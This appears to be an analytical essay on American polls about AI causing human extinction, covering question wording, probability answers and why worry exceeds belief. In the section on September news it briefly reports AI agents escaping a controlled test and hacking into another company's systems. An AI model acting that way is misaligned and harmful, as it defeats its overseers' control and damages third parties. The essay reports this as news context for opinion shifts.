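How the pollsters reach people probably contributes to this. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), a July survey, live interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers. If Quinnipiac used this method again in September, it probably recorded few undecided people because, as in Monmouth's 2023 telephone survey, respondents saw no "not sure" option. Random calls and YouGov's opt-in panel also reach different people.

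Quinnipiac's repeated questions give a better idea of what changed over those six months. In September, 53% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March. A 28-point rise in fear of extinction would be surprising if people's wider view of AI had stayed the same, though they could have become more afraid for humanity without changing their minds about their own daily lives.

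### Do people fear AI itself or the people who use it?

Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about harm to humanity from people using AI as a weapon or from AI systems acting on their own. People using AI concerned 52% more, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step direction. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity.

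CBS News and YouGov found the same order of concern two weeks earlier. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use AI to do harm.

Neither result shows how many people fear extinction from either source. "Harm" covers much smaller events than extinction, and Quinnipiac made respondents choose one answer, so the 52% may include people who are almost as concerned about autonomous agents. Given these answers, some of the 73% may have been thinking of a war or an engineered disease, so that figure is not a count of people worried about AI escaping human control.

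### How likely do Americans think it is?

In the Politico poll, 17% of adults thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. According to a Russian news report, Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, another 15% saw a very small risk, 7% saw none and 15% couldn't answer.

In total, 63% of respondents see at least a moderate risk that AI will end humanity, 37% see at least a significant risk, and 17% think it is almost certain. Only the last group clearly expects this to happen. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might reasonably call that a significant risk, given what is at stake, without expecting it.

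This may explain part of the difference between the Politico poll and The Argument's poll. In The Argument's poll, which Jain reported, 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely in late May and early June 2026. In the Politico poll, 37% saw at least a significant risk, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

In Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters called the destruction of humanity almost certain. Harris voters were more likely to call the risk significant (26% versus 17%) and to see at least a moderate risk (about 70% versus 60%). These differences are modest compared with the gap between liberals and conservatives on YouGov's worry question, though one poll grouped people by vote and the other by ideology.

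In the Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025, 53% expected AI to destroy humanity someday, according to press reports. That would be higher than the results of YouGov's worry question on either side of it, 43% in June 2025 and 45% in spring 2026. It would also be 9 points above the 44% who called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely in YouGov's second poll of April 2023. But press reports are weaker evidence than the pollster's own tables, and small changes in the question or the answers could produce a 9-point difference. The 53% supports the Politico result only in the general sense that a large share of Americans will agree that AI may destroy humanity when a question has no deadline.

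In August 2025, YouGov asked people to compare AI with other threats rather than estimate a probability. Nuclear war came first (55%), followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid or meteor (22%), while 16% chose AI. Among young adults, 21% chose AI, compared with 11% of people aged 65 and over.

Other causes could have crowded AI out of only some people's answers, because many people had room for AI on their list and didn't include it. The published shares add up to 208%, and 10% of respondents answered "don't know", so the rest picked about 2.3 causes each on average. For the average to be that low, at least a third of them must have left a choice unused.

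As with Rethink Priorities' ranking, a low place on the list doesn't mean people dismiss the risk, so the 16% and the 63% can both be accurate. Someone can also name AI as the most likely cause of an event they don't expect to happen.

### How large is the gap now?

In the recent polls, the gap between worry and belief varies widely with the figures compared. YouGov's spring worry figure is 18 points below Politico's total of 63% for belief, while Quinnipiac's worry figure is 10 points above it. If only people who are almost certain count as believing in extinction, Quinnipiac's worry figure is 56 points higher than belief.

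The Quinnipiac and Politico polls are the most comparable, because both surveyed adults, were published in September 2026 and set no deadline. Most of the 10-point gap disappears when undecided people are left out, as Quinnipiac's 73% and Politico's 63% both become 74%. The results were similarly close in April 2023, when YouGov asked both questions without a deadline and found a two-point gap.

The exact match is partly a coincidence. Counting people who saw only a moderate risk adds 26 points to the Politico total, and some of them would have fallen above or below the cutoff if the poll had offered different answer choices.

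None of these polls can update Rethink Priorities' April 2023 estimates of 22% for extinction within fifty years and 9% within ten. They don't show whether American opinion has changed since then, or how large the gap would be today if the likelihood question named either period.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. In February and March 2026, the center asked 1,330 adults from its probability panel what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. Of these, 17% expected a positive impact, 32% an equal mix of positive and negative, 20% a somewhat negative impact and 22% a very negative one, while 9% weren't sure.

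A person who expects AI to end humanity by 2036 would presumably call its impact by then very negative. So the share of adults who held that expectation in early 2026 was probably no higher than about 22%, or a little more if some of them answered "not sure". It was probably much lower, since people can also expect a very negative impact because of lost jobs or false information. The limit doesn't apply to everyone who sees some chance of extinction, because someone who thought it moderately likely within ten years, but not the most likely outcome, could have chosen a milder answer.

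This limit is consistent with the share staying at its 2023 level of 9% or doubling since then. Given this limit, it would be misleading to read the Politico result as a forecast for the near future. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's own summary that AI could destroy humanity "one day".

### What the September news may have added

The Politico, CBS News and Quinnipiac polls all came out during an unusual month for AI news. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In early September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that at more than 10% within the next decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development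 of advanced AI, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction genuinely believed their warnings, while 26% thought the leaders were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important.

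News like this can raise a poll result in several ways. Some people may have learned something that changed their estimate of the risk. Others may have had no view until that week and repeated what they had just heard. The warnings may also have made people more willing to admit a fear that had seemed eccentric. A single poll can't distinguish between these effects, and Public First began interviewing after the story had made headlines.

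The few questions that pollsters had also asked earlier in the year suggest a small effect on general opinion. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of adults who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. But a change of 3 points between samples of about 1,300 could be chance. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life hardly changed between March and September.

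Fear of extinction could have risen more than that, since most of the September warnings were about extinction. YouGov's worry question is the best available check because YouGov also asked it before the news broke. The rough national estimate for September is 51%, which would be 6 points above the spring result. Even if the news caused the whole increase, most people who were worried in September would have been worried without it.

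Such a rise may not last. YouGov first asked its worry question in April 2023, within days of the open letter that called for a pause in AI development. By the end of 2024, the share who were concerned had fallen 10 points.

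## What do people mean by "likely" or "15%"?

Research on how people judge rare events gives good reason to doubt that people who answer "likely" or "15%" mean roughly what readers take them to mean. Unless they do, the likelihood figure is not a more sober measure of public opinion than the worry figure, though it can look like one because it is usually lower when the likelihood question has a deadline.

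### One survey with three typical answers

On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It recruited 2,503 people through Prolific and paid them £0.60 for about four minutes. It kept the 2,407 who completed the survey and passed two attention checks, questions that people get right only if they are reading. It adjusted the answers to represent the adult population, using the same regression method as in April.

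The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. An estimated 13% of adults saw no chance (uncertainty range 11.1% to 14.6%).

The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers, as also happened with the April guesses about what other people believed. Rethink Priorities warned that the mean could mislead readers and recommended showing the whole distribution. It also warned that people who answer with a percentage may not understand what the number implies, and it expected the answers to be very sensitive to the question's wording and the answer options.

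What respondents had just read may also have affected their estimates. The survey was about the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction from AI. If Rethink Priorities asked its questions in the order it lists them, respondents read that statement before they estimated the risk. Some may have reasoned that experts wouldn't call for action against a one-in-a-million danger.

### Ten answers that fit the results

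A small invented sample shows how many headlines such results can support. Suppose that ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 85%. The answers add up to 262, so the mean is 26.2%. The middle two are 10 and 20, so the median is 15%. The only number that appears twice is 1, and one person in ten answers zero, which is close to 13%. All of these statements about the sample are true:

- The average answer is 26%.
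- Half say 15% or less.
- Two in ten think extinction more likely than not.
- Nine in ten see some chance.

The share of people who find extinction "likely" depends on the cutoff the analyst chooses. Six in ten people put the chance at 10% or more, five in ten at 20% or more, and three in ten at 50% or more. Changing the last cutoff from "at least 50%" to "more than 50%" lowers the share from three in ten to two in ten.

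Readers also can't use the mean and median to calculate the share of respondents who think extinction is more likely than not. The table shows the original sample between two others with the same mean, median, most common answer and number of zeros.

| Ten invented answers (%) | Mean | Median | Most common | Above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 13, 14, 16, 38, 39, 40, 100 | 26.2 | 15 | 1 | 1 in 10 |
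| 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60, 85 | 26.2 | 15 | 1 | 2 in 10 |
| 0, 1, 1, 13, 14, 16, 52, 53, 55, 57 | 26.2 | 15 | 1 | 4 in 10 |

A journalist who knew only Rethink Priorities' summary figures could not tell which of these samples was closest to the real one.

### When 50% means "I don't know"

Some people who answer 50% don't mean a probability. In surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, people answer 50 suspiciously often. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use to say they have no idea. The excess of 50s appeared when respondents had to come up with their own number, but not when they could choose from a list of options.

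*Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) checked this explanation with 1,020 people. Respondents judged their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then said whether their number was a good estimate or they didn't know. They were more likely to say "don't know" about an answer of 50% than about other answers. The numbers people said this about were also less closely related to their age, illnesses and visits to specialists, so they carried less information about the actual risk.

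Excluding the false 50s from a survey like Rethink Priorities' would lower the typical answer. In the invented sample, removing the one answer of 50% lowers the mean from 26% to 24% and the median from 15% to 10%. In the real survey, if one answer in ten was a false 50, the mean of the other answers would be (26 − 0.1 × 50) / 0.9, or about 23%.

But people who say "fifty-fifty" don't necessarily think the chance is low. *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) examined how to redistribute the surplus answers of 50%. Its comparisons suggested that the people who gave these answers might choose any number from 0 to 100 if they saw a scale. A scale would then spread these answers out without changing the mean much.

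A larger experiment had a similar result. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, asked 5,366 Dutch adults 18 questions, mostly about health. They randomly assigned some to type a percentage and others to mark a point on a line from 0 to 100. Answers of exactly 0, 50 or 100 made up 31% of the typed answers and only 5% of those on the line. Part of that difference arose because the line recorded two decimals, so a mark at 50.37 didn't count as 50. After rounding to whole numbers, the shares were 32% and 15%, and answers of 50 accounted for only about 4 points of the difference. The average answers did not differ systematically between the two formats.

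False 50s are therefore a bigger problem for a headline about the share of people who gave a chance of at least 50% than for the mean. If that share is small, a few percentage points make a large difference to it.

### One word, many numbers

A verbal scale avoids false precision, but readers have to guess what chance each word stands for. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, wonders what people mean when they call AI risk "high". They could mean 2%, which is high given the consequences, or 40%, while she herself would think of 80%.

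Some organisations try to solve this by publishing a table that ties each word to a range of numbers. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment that tested how well 1,202 people's understanding matched such a table. People who received probabilities as words matched the table less closely than people who received numbers, on all three measures. They were also worse at telling low probabilities from high ones. Giving people both words and numbers worked no better than giving them numbers alone.

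Pollsters who ask about AI don't even give respondents a table matching words to percentages. In April 2023, YouGov found that 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but it hadn't told them whether "somewhat likely" meant 10%, 30% or 60%.

Rethink Priorities' two surveys suggest that people use words like "likely" loosely. In April, an estimated 66% of adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely", but in June only 13% put the chance at zero. Unless opinion changed a lot between the surveys, most people who chose "not at all likely" saw some chance of extinction.

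Some people who answered "not at all likely" may even have seen a considerable chance. They made up 66% of the population, but two months later, in June, only half gave a probability of 15% or less. If people had stayed in the same order from least to most convinced, some of the "not at all likely" group would have answered more than 15% in June. The later deadline in the June question could explain part of this, but it would still be a mistake to read "not at all likely" as "impossible".

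### Chances below 1%

Percentages work badly for very small chances. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 has to either answer 0.01% or round to 0% or 1%. Most people round, and in the Dutch experiment hardly anyone who typed a percentage used decimals.

People who answer zero can have quite different beliefs. In *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011) explain that, when asked about swine flu, one person can answer 0% because they feel invulnerable and another because they are rounding down a small risk. When people gave an answer between 0 and 1%, the researchers showed them a magnified version of that range. Fewer people then answered zero, and the more precise answers better predicted their attitudes and the behavior they reported.

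Magnifying the range for everyone from the start is riskier. An earlier scale did this, and *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale* (Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues, 2005) tested whether it lowered answers about unlikely events. Bruine de Bruin and Carman cite the paper as criticizing the scale for artificially pushing people towards low numbers.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* notes several forecasts of exactly zero in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, mostly from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The paper supposes that these forecasters meant "astronomically low". Some of the 13% in Rethink Priorities' survey may have meant the same.

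People have difficulties with tiny numbers besides rounding. In *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson ran five experiments in which people converted proportions below 1% between frequencies, decimals and displays of dots. Participants made systematic errors in perceiving the quantities, in responding and in converting one form to another.

But rounding hardly affects Rethink Priorities' main results. Suppose 30% of adults answered 1% but meant one in a million. Correcting their answers would lower the mean by only 0.3 percentage points and wouldn't change the median, because those people were already below it.

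A more serious possibility is that people who gave middling numbers also meant "very unlikely". Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, gives an example in the 80,000 Hours interview. An interviewer on a *New York Times* podcast asked Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, she said that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a low number. When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%. Her optimistic answer was the same as the public's median answer in June 2023.

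### The same people in another format

Karger's institute tested how much the format matters by asking the same people twice. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's earlier tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months without either group materially changing the other's views. For comparison, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates through Prolific about the same risks.

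When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. The AI estimate looked reasonable because it fell between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI specialists' 3% at the end of the tournament.

The institute then went back to the graduates and showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to estimate each extinction risk by completing the phrase "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The first median for AI was 600,000 times the second.

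The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show how much each contributed. The examples clearly influenced some people. When the institute removed the rarest ones in a follow-up, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger says they may have been poor judges of small chances or may have been trying to say that the risk was very low. Either way, they treated the examples as a scale and picked the bottom of it. Public First's list of six probabilities could have had a similar effect.

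The answer format itself could affect people's estimates. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a risk of "1 in 20" as greater than a risk of 5%. If so, a respondent who wants to express a slight risk would give a lower probability in the "1 in X" form than as a percentage. That fits the direction of the change, but it seems unlikely to explain a 600,000-fold difference.

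The lower estimates are not necessarily the right ones. Examples can also raise an estimate. Rodriguez first guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, and he said the true figure was about 1 in 50,000. The example improved her answer, which Karger could check against statistics on deaths, but nobody can check an estimate of human extinction that way.

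*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute's appeal for advice on further research, says that people mostly ignore very small chances but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. A poll about extinction asks them to do that, so it may produce higher estimates than people hold the rest of the time.

Surveys that ask for a percentage also get different answers. The graduates' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, while Rethink Priorities' median for the same outcome and year was 15%. Both samples came from Prolific. Rethink Priorities adjusted its results to represent all adults, and its survey featured a public warning about extinction, but neither difference obviously explains a median more than seven times as high.

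Expertise doesn't remove these effects. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, asked about future milestones in two ways. One version asked for the year by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The other asked for its chance of happening within 10, 25 or 50 years. The researchers' answers depended on the version in every prediction question, although a consistent forecaster would express the same expectations in both. The analysts averaged the results from the two versions.

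### Agreement, carelessness and guesswork

Dreksler and colleagues list response bias as one difficulty in interpreting surveys about AI. In questions about extinction, the direction of the bias depends on its cause and on the answer choices.

Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, would inflate the results of polls that ask whether people agree that AI could threaten humanity. It should have little effect on questions that ask for a percentage or a degree of likelihood, because they don't contain a statement to agree with.

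Careless answers would push most likelihood figures up. Someone who picks a number from 0 to 100 at random will answer 50% on average, well above Rethink Priorities' mean of 26%. The effect on the mean is small. If 5% of respondents had answered at random, the mean for everyone else would have been 24.7%. The effect on the reported share of people with a rare opinion can be much larger. If only 2% of people truly thought extinction more likely than not, but 5% of respondents answered at random, half of the random answers would be above 50% and the poll would report about 4.4%.

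On a short verbal scale, random answers pull each option's share towards an even split. Politico's risk scale had five answers, plus a group who couldn't say. Random choices among these six options would put about 17% in "almost certain". The poll recorded the same share, so a few careless respondents would hardly have changed it.

Joke answers also raise the mean, even if as many people jokingly answer 0% as 100%. Rethink Priorities' mean was 26%, so an answer of 100% is 74 points above it, while an answer of 0% is only 26 points below. Attention checks are meant to catch people who aren't reading, so they miss people who read the question and answer as a joke. Some of the people who told YouGov in April 2023 that an alien invasion was likely to end humanity may have been joking.

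Pseudo-opinions, answers that people make up on the spot, are probably more common than jokes. Few Americans had probably worked out a probability of human extinction before a pollster asked for one. When a question asks for a percentage, guesses near the middle of the range raise the figure. When it offers a verbal scale that starts at "not at all likely", people without a view may choose the first answer, which lowers the figure. Rethink Priorities' 22% from April could therefore be too low, even if its mean of 26% from June is too high.

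A "not sure" option lets these people opt out only if they are willing to admit they have no opinion. A better test would be to ask the same people the same question a few weeks later. If many of them changed their answers while the totals stayed the same, the poll would have been recording guesses. The totals alone can't show this, because guesses can add up to similar totals each time.

### Why the answers are not just noise

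Despite these problems, people don't answer at random. More of them expect extinction when the deadline is longer. But this is fairly weak evidence that they have real beliefs about AI, because anyone who sees both deadlines can work out that the longer one leaves more time for things to go wrong.

The way people rank threats is better evidence. Rethink Priorities in April 2023 and YouGov in April 2023 and August 2025 all asked about nuclear weapons or nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, asteroids and AI. Of these five, the nuclear threat came first and AI came last in all three surveys, even though people rated each cause in one survey and picked from a list in the other two. If the order had been random each time, there would have been a 1 in 400 chance that the second and third surveys both matched the first at the top and bottom.

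People can rank risks in a consistent order without their answers being probabilities. They may rank nuclear war first because they have heard about it all their lives and can easily picture it.

In other areas, stated probabilities do predict what happens. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) review American surveys in which people estimated their chances of reaching a certain age. The average estimates were close to life-table figures, and individuals' estimates helped to predict who survived. In the paper's own experiment, people's estimates of their risk of dying were related to their age and health, whichever answer format was used.

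These results show that ordinary people can express useful beliefs as percentages. But Bruine de Bruin and Carman's review suggests that such estimates are useful because people can sum up what they know about themselves, such as their illnesses and habits. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about human extinction, so the usefulness of people's estimates about their health is only limited support for relying on their estimates about AI.

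The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment also offers some support for this. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median for extinction from AI was 40% of their median for extinction from any cause. In the "1 in X" format, it was 50%. Comparing medians is a rough method, but the format hardly changed the share of the total danger that the graduates attributed to AI, even though it hugely changed their estimates of the danger itself.

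## Why would people worry about something they think unlikely?

Worrying that AI will end humanity is consistent with thinking it unlikely. Some people who say they worry may mean only that extinction would be terrible. Others may think that even a small chance deserves concern. Fear may also depend more on what people can picture than on the odds. Research on other risks supports each explanation to some extent, but the polls on AI can't show how much each one contributes to the gap between worry and belief.

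### What "concerned" can mean

As Rethink Priorities noted, "concerned" can refer to probability, severity or anxiety. People also tend to answer the question they think a pollster is really asking. Someone might choose "very concerned" mainly to say that the end of the human race would be very bad. Such answers would raise the worry figure without showing that anyone is afraid of AI.

Most respondents can't have been answering only about how bad the end of humanity would be, though. That outcome would be the same whatever the cause, yet in YouGov's second poll of April 2023 concern ranged from 25% for an alien invasion to 66% for nuclear weapons. Concern mostly followed perceived likelihood, with a correlation of 0.88 (out of a maximum of 1) across the poll's nine causes between the share concerned about a cause and the share who called it likely. Correlations between group totals are usually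 stronger than correlations between individual answers, so this doesn't show that each worried person thought the outcome likely.

Many of the people who said they were concerned did not worry much about AI from day to day either. If only 28% of adults had at least a fair amount of daily worry about AI, as Rethink Priorities estimated, then at least 18% (46 − 28) were concerned about extinction but had less daily worry than that, or about two in five of those who were concerned.

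Some people may say they are "concerned" when they mean that they judge something to be a public problem, as they might with the national debt. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* reports an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans in which 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. About 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, and only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves. Extinction would kill the respondent along with everyone else, so fear of it should raise both answers. But the survey asked about AI's effects in general, many of which, such as false information in elections, affect society more than any one person.

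Low concern is just as ambiguous, because a concern rating doesn't show the reason behind it. Of the 16 AI issues in that survey, participants were least concerned about AI systems suffering. Travis M. suggests that they may have thought it improbable or thought it wouldn't matter if it happened.

### How a small chance can justify concern

Most theories of risky choice assume that people judge how bad each outcome would be and how likely it is, then combine the two. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives the expected loss. Suppose someone thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will kill all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States:

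0.02 × 340,000,000 = 6,800,000

An expected loss of 6.8 million lives is a good reason for concern, and this person could still truthfully tell a pollster that extinction is unlikely. The 2% is a realistic example, since it was the median estimate of the college graduates whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed. Even without counting deaths across the country, many people would worry about a 2% chance of dying together with their whole family.

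However, the argument depends on the probability used. When the same graduates answered in the "1 in X" format, their median was 1 in 30 million, which makes the expected loss about 11 lives. The calculation could therefore justify great alarm or almost none in the same people, depending on the answer format.

Respondents may not have decided how much to worry by multiplying each harm's probability by its severity. If they had, they should have been more concerned about extinction than about most lesser harms, unless they put the chance of extinction extremely low or thought the other harms nearly certain and very serious. But in YouGov's spring 2026 survey, extinction worried fewer people than any of the 15 lesser harms, including AI reinforcing society's biases.

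People don't seem to do this kind of arithmetic with smaller risks. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) describes a study in which people deciding whether to buy protection such as a warranty talked about peace of mind and sleeping well at night. They didn't think about the probability of a breakdown unless the researchers supplied it.

### When feelings don't follow the odds

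Loewenstein and colleagues argue that people respond to danger with both a judgement and a feeling, which have partly different causes. The judgement depends largely on how likely and how bad the outcome is. The feeling also depends on how vividly a person can imagine the outcome, how soon it might come and whether they have been through something similar. This is why people can fear plane crashes they know to be very rare, yet feel little fear of car accidents, which are more common.

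Laboratory studies with electric shocks suggest that people can fear an unlikely event as much as a likely one. Researchers told participants how likely they were to receive a shock at the end of a countdown, and measured their heart rate and skin conductance as they waited. Participants became more aroused when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability of the shock made no difference unless it was zero.

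In another experiment, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid an unpleasant outcome that had a 1% or a 99% chance of happening.

| Outcome to avoid | Price at 1% | Price at 99% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 times |
| A brief, painful electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 times |

People would pay less than 50% more to avoid the shock when it was 99 times as likely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of insensitivity "probability neglect". If worry about AI works the same way, a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might be nearly as worried as one who puts it at 20%, and surveys would find many more people who worry about extinction than who think it likely.

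Worry about AI can't be as all-or-nothing as arousal before a shock. In YouGov's second poll, nobody who answered the worry question had called extinction from AI impossible, yet only about half (46 of every 90) were concerned. Either the odds affected how much they worried, or many could accept that extinction was possible without picturing it.

Some of the evidence in the review is weaker than the rest. In one study, probability had a statistically significant effect on the prices people would pay for risky investments but not on how much they expected to worry. The test statistics were 4.64 for price and 1.69 for worry. With more than 6,600 degrees of freedom, both correspond to less than 0.1% of the relevant variation, so probability had very little effect on either.

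Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found only a weak correlation between perceived risk and worry, even when both answers were about the same hazard. He suggests that the link may depend on whether the hazard is abstract or something people can see and feel. Extinction from AI is highly abstract, whereas participants in the shock experiments could feel the hazard within minutes. Those experiments may therefore overstate how strongly people react to AI.

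### What makes a risk frightening

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found that two groups of characteristics explain much of how people perceive hazards. The first, which they called "dread", includes a lack of control, a feeling of dread and the potential for catastrophe. The second includes being new, unfamiliar, hard to observe or slow to cause harm. Extinction from AI plausibly scores high on both, whatever its probability. After accounting for probabilities and outcomes, a later study found that dread still helped explain how risky people thought something was.

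Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, argues that this list leaves out the sense that a technology tampers with nature, which he considers important to whether people accept it. Someone who objects to machines that think might express that objection as concern about extinction, and a question about how likely extinction is wouldn't capture the objection.

Slovic's group also found that people tend to see activities they dislike as both high in risk and low in benefit. *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006) calls this use of feelings to make judgments the "affect heuristic". It could explain why concern about extinction in YouGov's surveys fell and recovered along with the share of Americans who expected AI to harm society.

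Vivid descriptions can also increase worry. In one study, people were willing to pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than against death from "all possible causes", which would include terrorism. Similarly, YouGov's respondents were more concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity than about humanity ending from any cause.

### Worry still depends partly on perceived probability

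Probability still has some effect on how people feel about a risk. *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* surveyed 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 people without their expertise. How much people worried depended largely on how probable they thought the harm was. The experts gave lower probabilities than the non-experts. A second study of 91 non-experts had the same main results.

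This is hard to reconcile with Sjöberg's weak correlations, unless the choice of hazards or the way researchers measured worry explains the difference. But it fits Rethink Priorities' finding that people who expected AI to cause extinction worried more about AI.

Worry can also make people think a risk is more likely. In an experiment by Johnson and Tversky, people who had read sad newspaper articles gave higher estimates of the risk of death from various causes than people who had read happy ones. Some of YouGov's respondents may therefore have called extinction from AI likely because they were already worried about it. A correlation between worry and belief would not show which caused the other.

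### Which answer better predicts what people do?

Studies of other risks suggest that worry is more closely tied to behaviour than perceived probability is. *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* found that how much people worried largely explained differences in how much they wanted action to reduce risks. *Worry about skin cancer mediates the relation of perceived cancer risk and sunscreen use* (Kiviniemi and Ellis, 2014) found that worry accounted for a link between perceived risk and sunscreen use. People who thought their risk was higher worried more, and people who worried more used more sunscreen.

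Experience of a disaster seems to have a similar effect. People who have been through a flood or an earthquake, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy insurance. One study found that this remained true after accounting for how likely they thought another disaster was.

Loewenstein and colleagues also report a small study in which 115 students imagined finding out that their taxi driver was drunk, with a five-mile walk as the only alternative. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students expected to be more worried than the average student would be (3.71 versus 3.16) and thought themselves more likely to get out (2.93 versus 2.39). Students who saw a larger difference in worry between themselves and the average student also tended to see a larger difference in behaviour. The correlation was fairly strong, at 0.58, which is equivalent to about a third of the variation. But the students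 were only imagining the journey, and the study did not compare their worry with their estimates of the chance of a crash.

These results don't show that YouGov's worry figure predicts behaviour well. The studies mostly measured worry about personal dangers that people could reduce, for example by putting on sunscreen. Someone concerned about human extinction has no such simple precaution to take, and may be reporting a judgement rather than a feeling.

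### How a survey could separate the explanations

Pollsters could ask the same people, in separate questions, how likely they think extinction from AI is, how bad it would be and how anxious it makes them. They could then see which answers best predict the reply to YouGov's worry question. An experiment could go further, as in the table below.

| What the pollster varies at random | If people weigh expected loss | If vivid feelings matter most |
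|---|---|---|
| A forecast that puts the risk at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 | Concern rises steeply with the forecast | Concern hardly changes |
| A plain or a vivid description, with the same forecast | Concern hardly changes | Concern is higher after the vivid one |
| A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity or all of it | Concern is much higher for extinction | Concern depends on which is easier to picture |

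If none of these changes made much difference, people might be using "concerned" to mean only that extinction would be bad. The pollster would also have to check whether respondents believed the forecast, because someone who thinks experts exaggerate might give the same answer whatever the forecast was.

### People who expect disaster without worrying

The opposite combination, belief without worry, is also common. *Public Apathetic about Nuclear Terrorism*, from Pew Research Center, reports a poll from the 1990s in which 72% of Americans saw a chance that terrorists would attack a US city with a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, while 59% were not worried about it. These shares add up to 131%, so at least 31% of Americans must have held both views. But many of these people may have seen only a very small chance of an attack.

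CISAC's *Making the threat of nuclear war personal* cites a poll of millennials in which 54% thought a nuclear attack likely within the next decade, but nuclear weapons ranked last among their concerns, at 24%. Unless the poll limited how many concerns respondents could name, at least 30% thought an attack likely without being concerned about nuclear weapons.

Fatalism may explain why some people don't worry about a catastrophe they consider quite possible. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, describes preliminary evidence of a group who thought nuclear war quite possible but impossible to prevent, and who reported little anxiety. Survivalists, who stored food or built shelters, thought nuclear war likely but weren't worried because they expected to live through it. Expecting to survive makes no sense for extinction,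 but fatalism would fit AI well.

If fatalism reduces worry, people who think they can help should worry more, and several studies of young people found this. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) describes a Finnish survey of 6,851 people aged 12 to 18 in which those who felt able to help prevent war were more anxious about it. Among 913 students in California, the most worried were also more hopeful that nuclear war could be prevented. Counting only worried respondents as alarmed about AI could therefore miss the most pessimistic ones.

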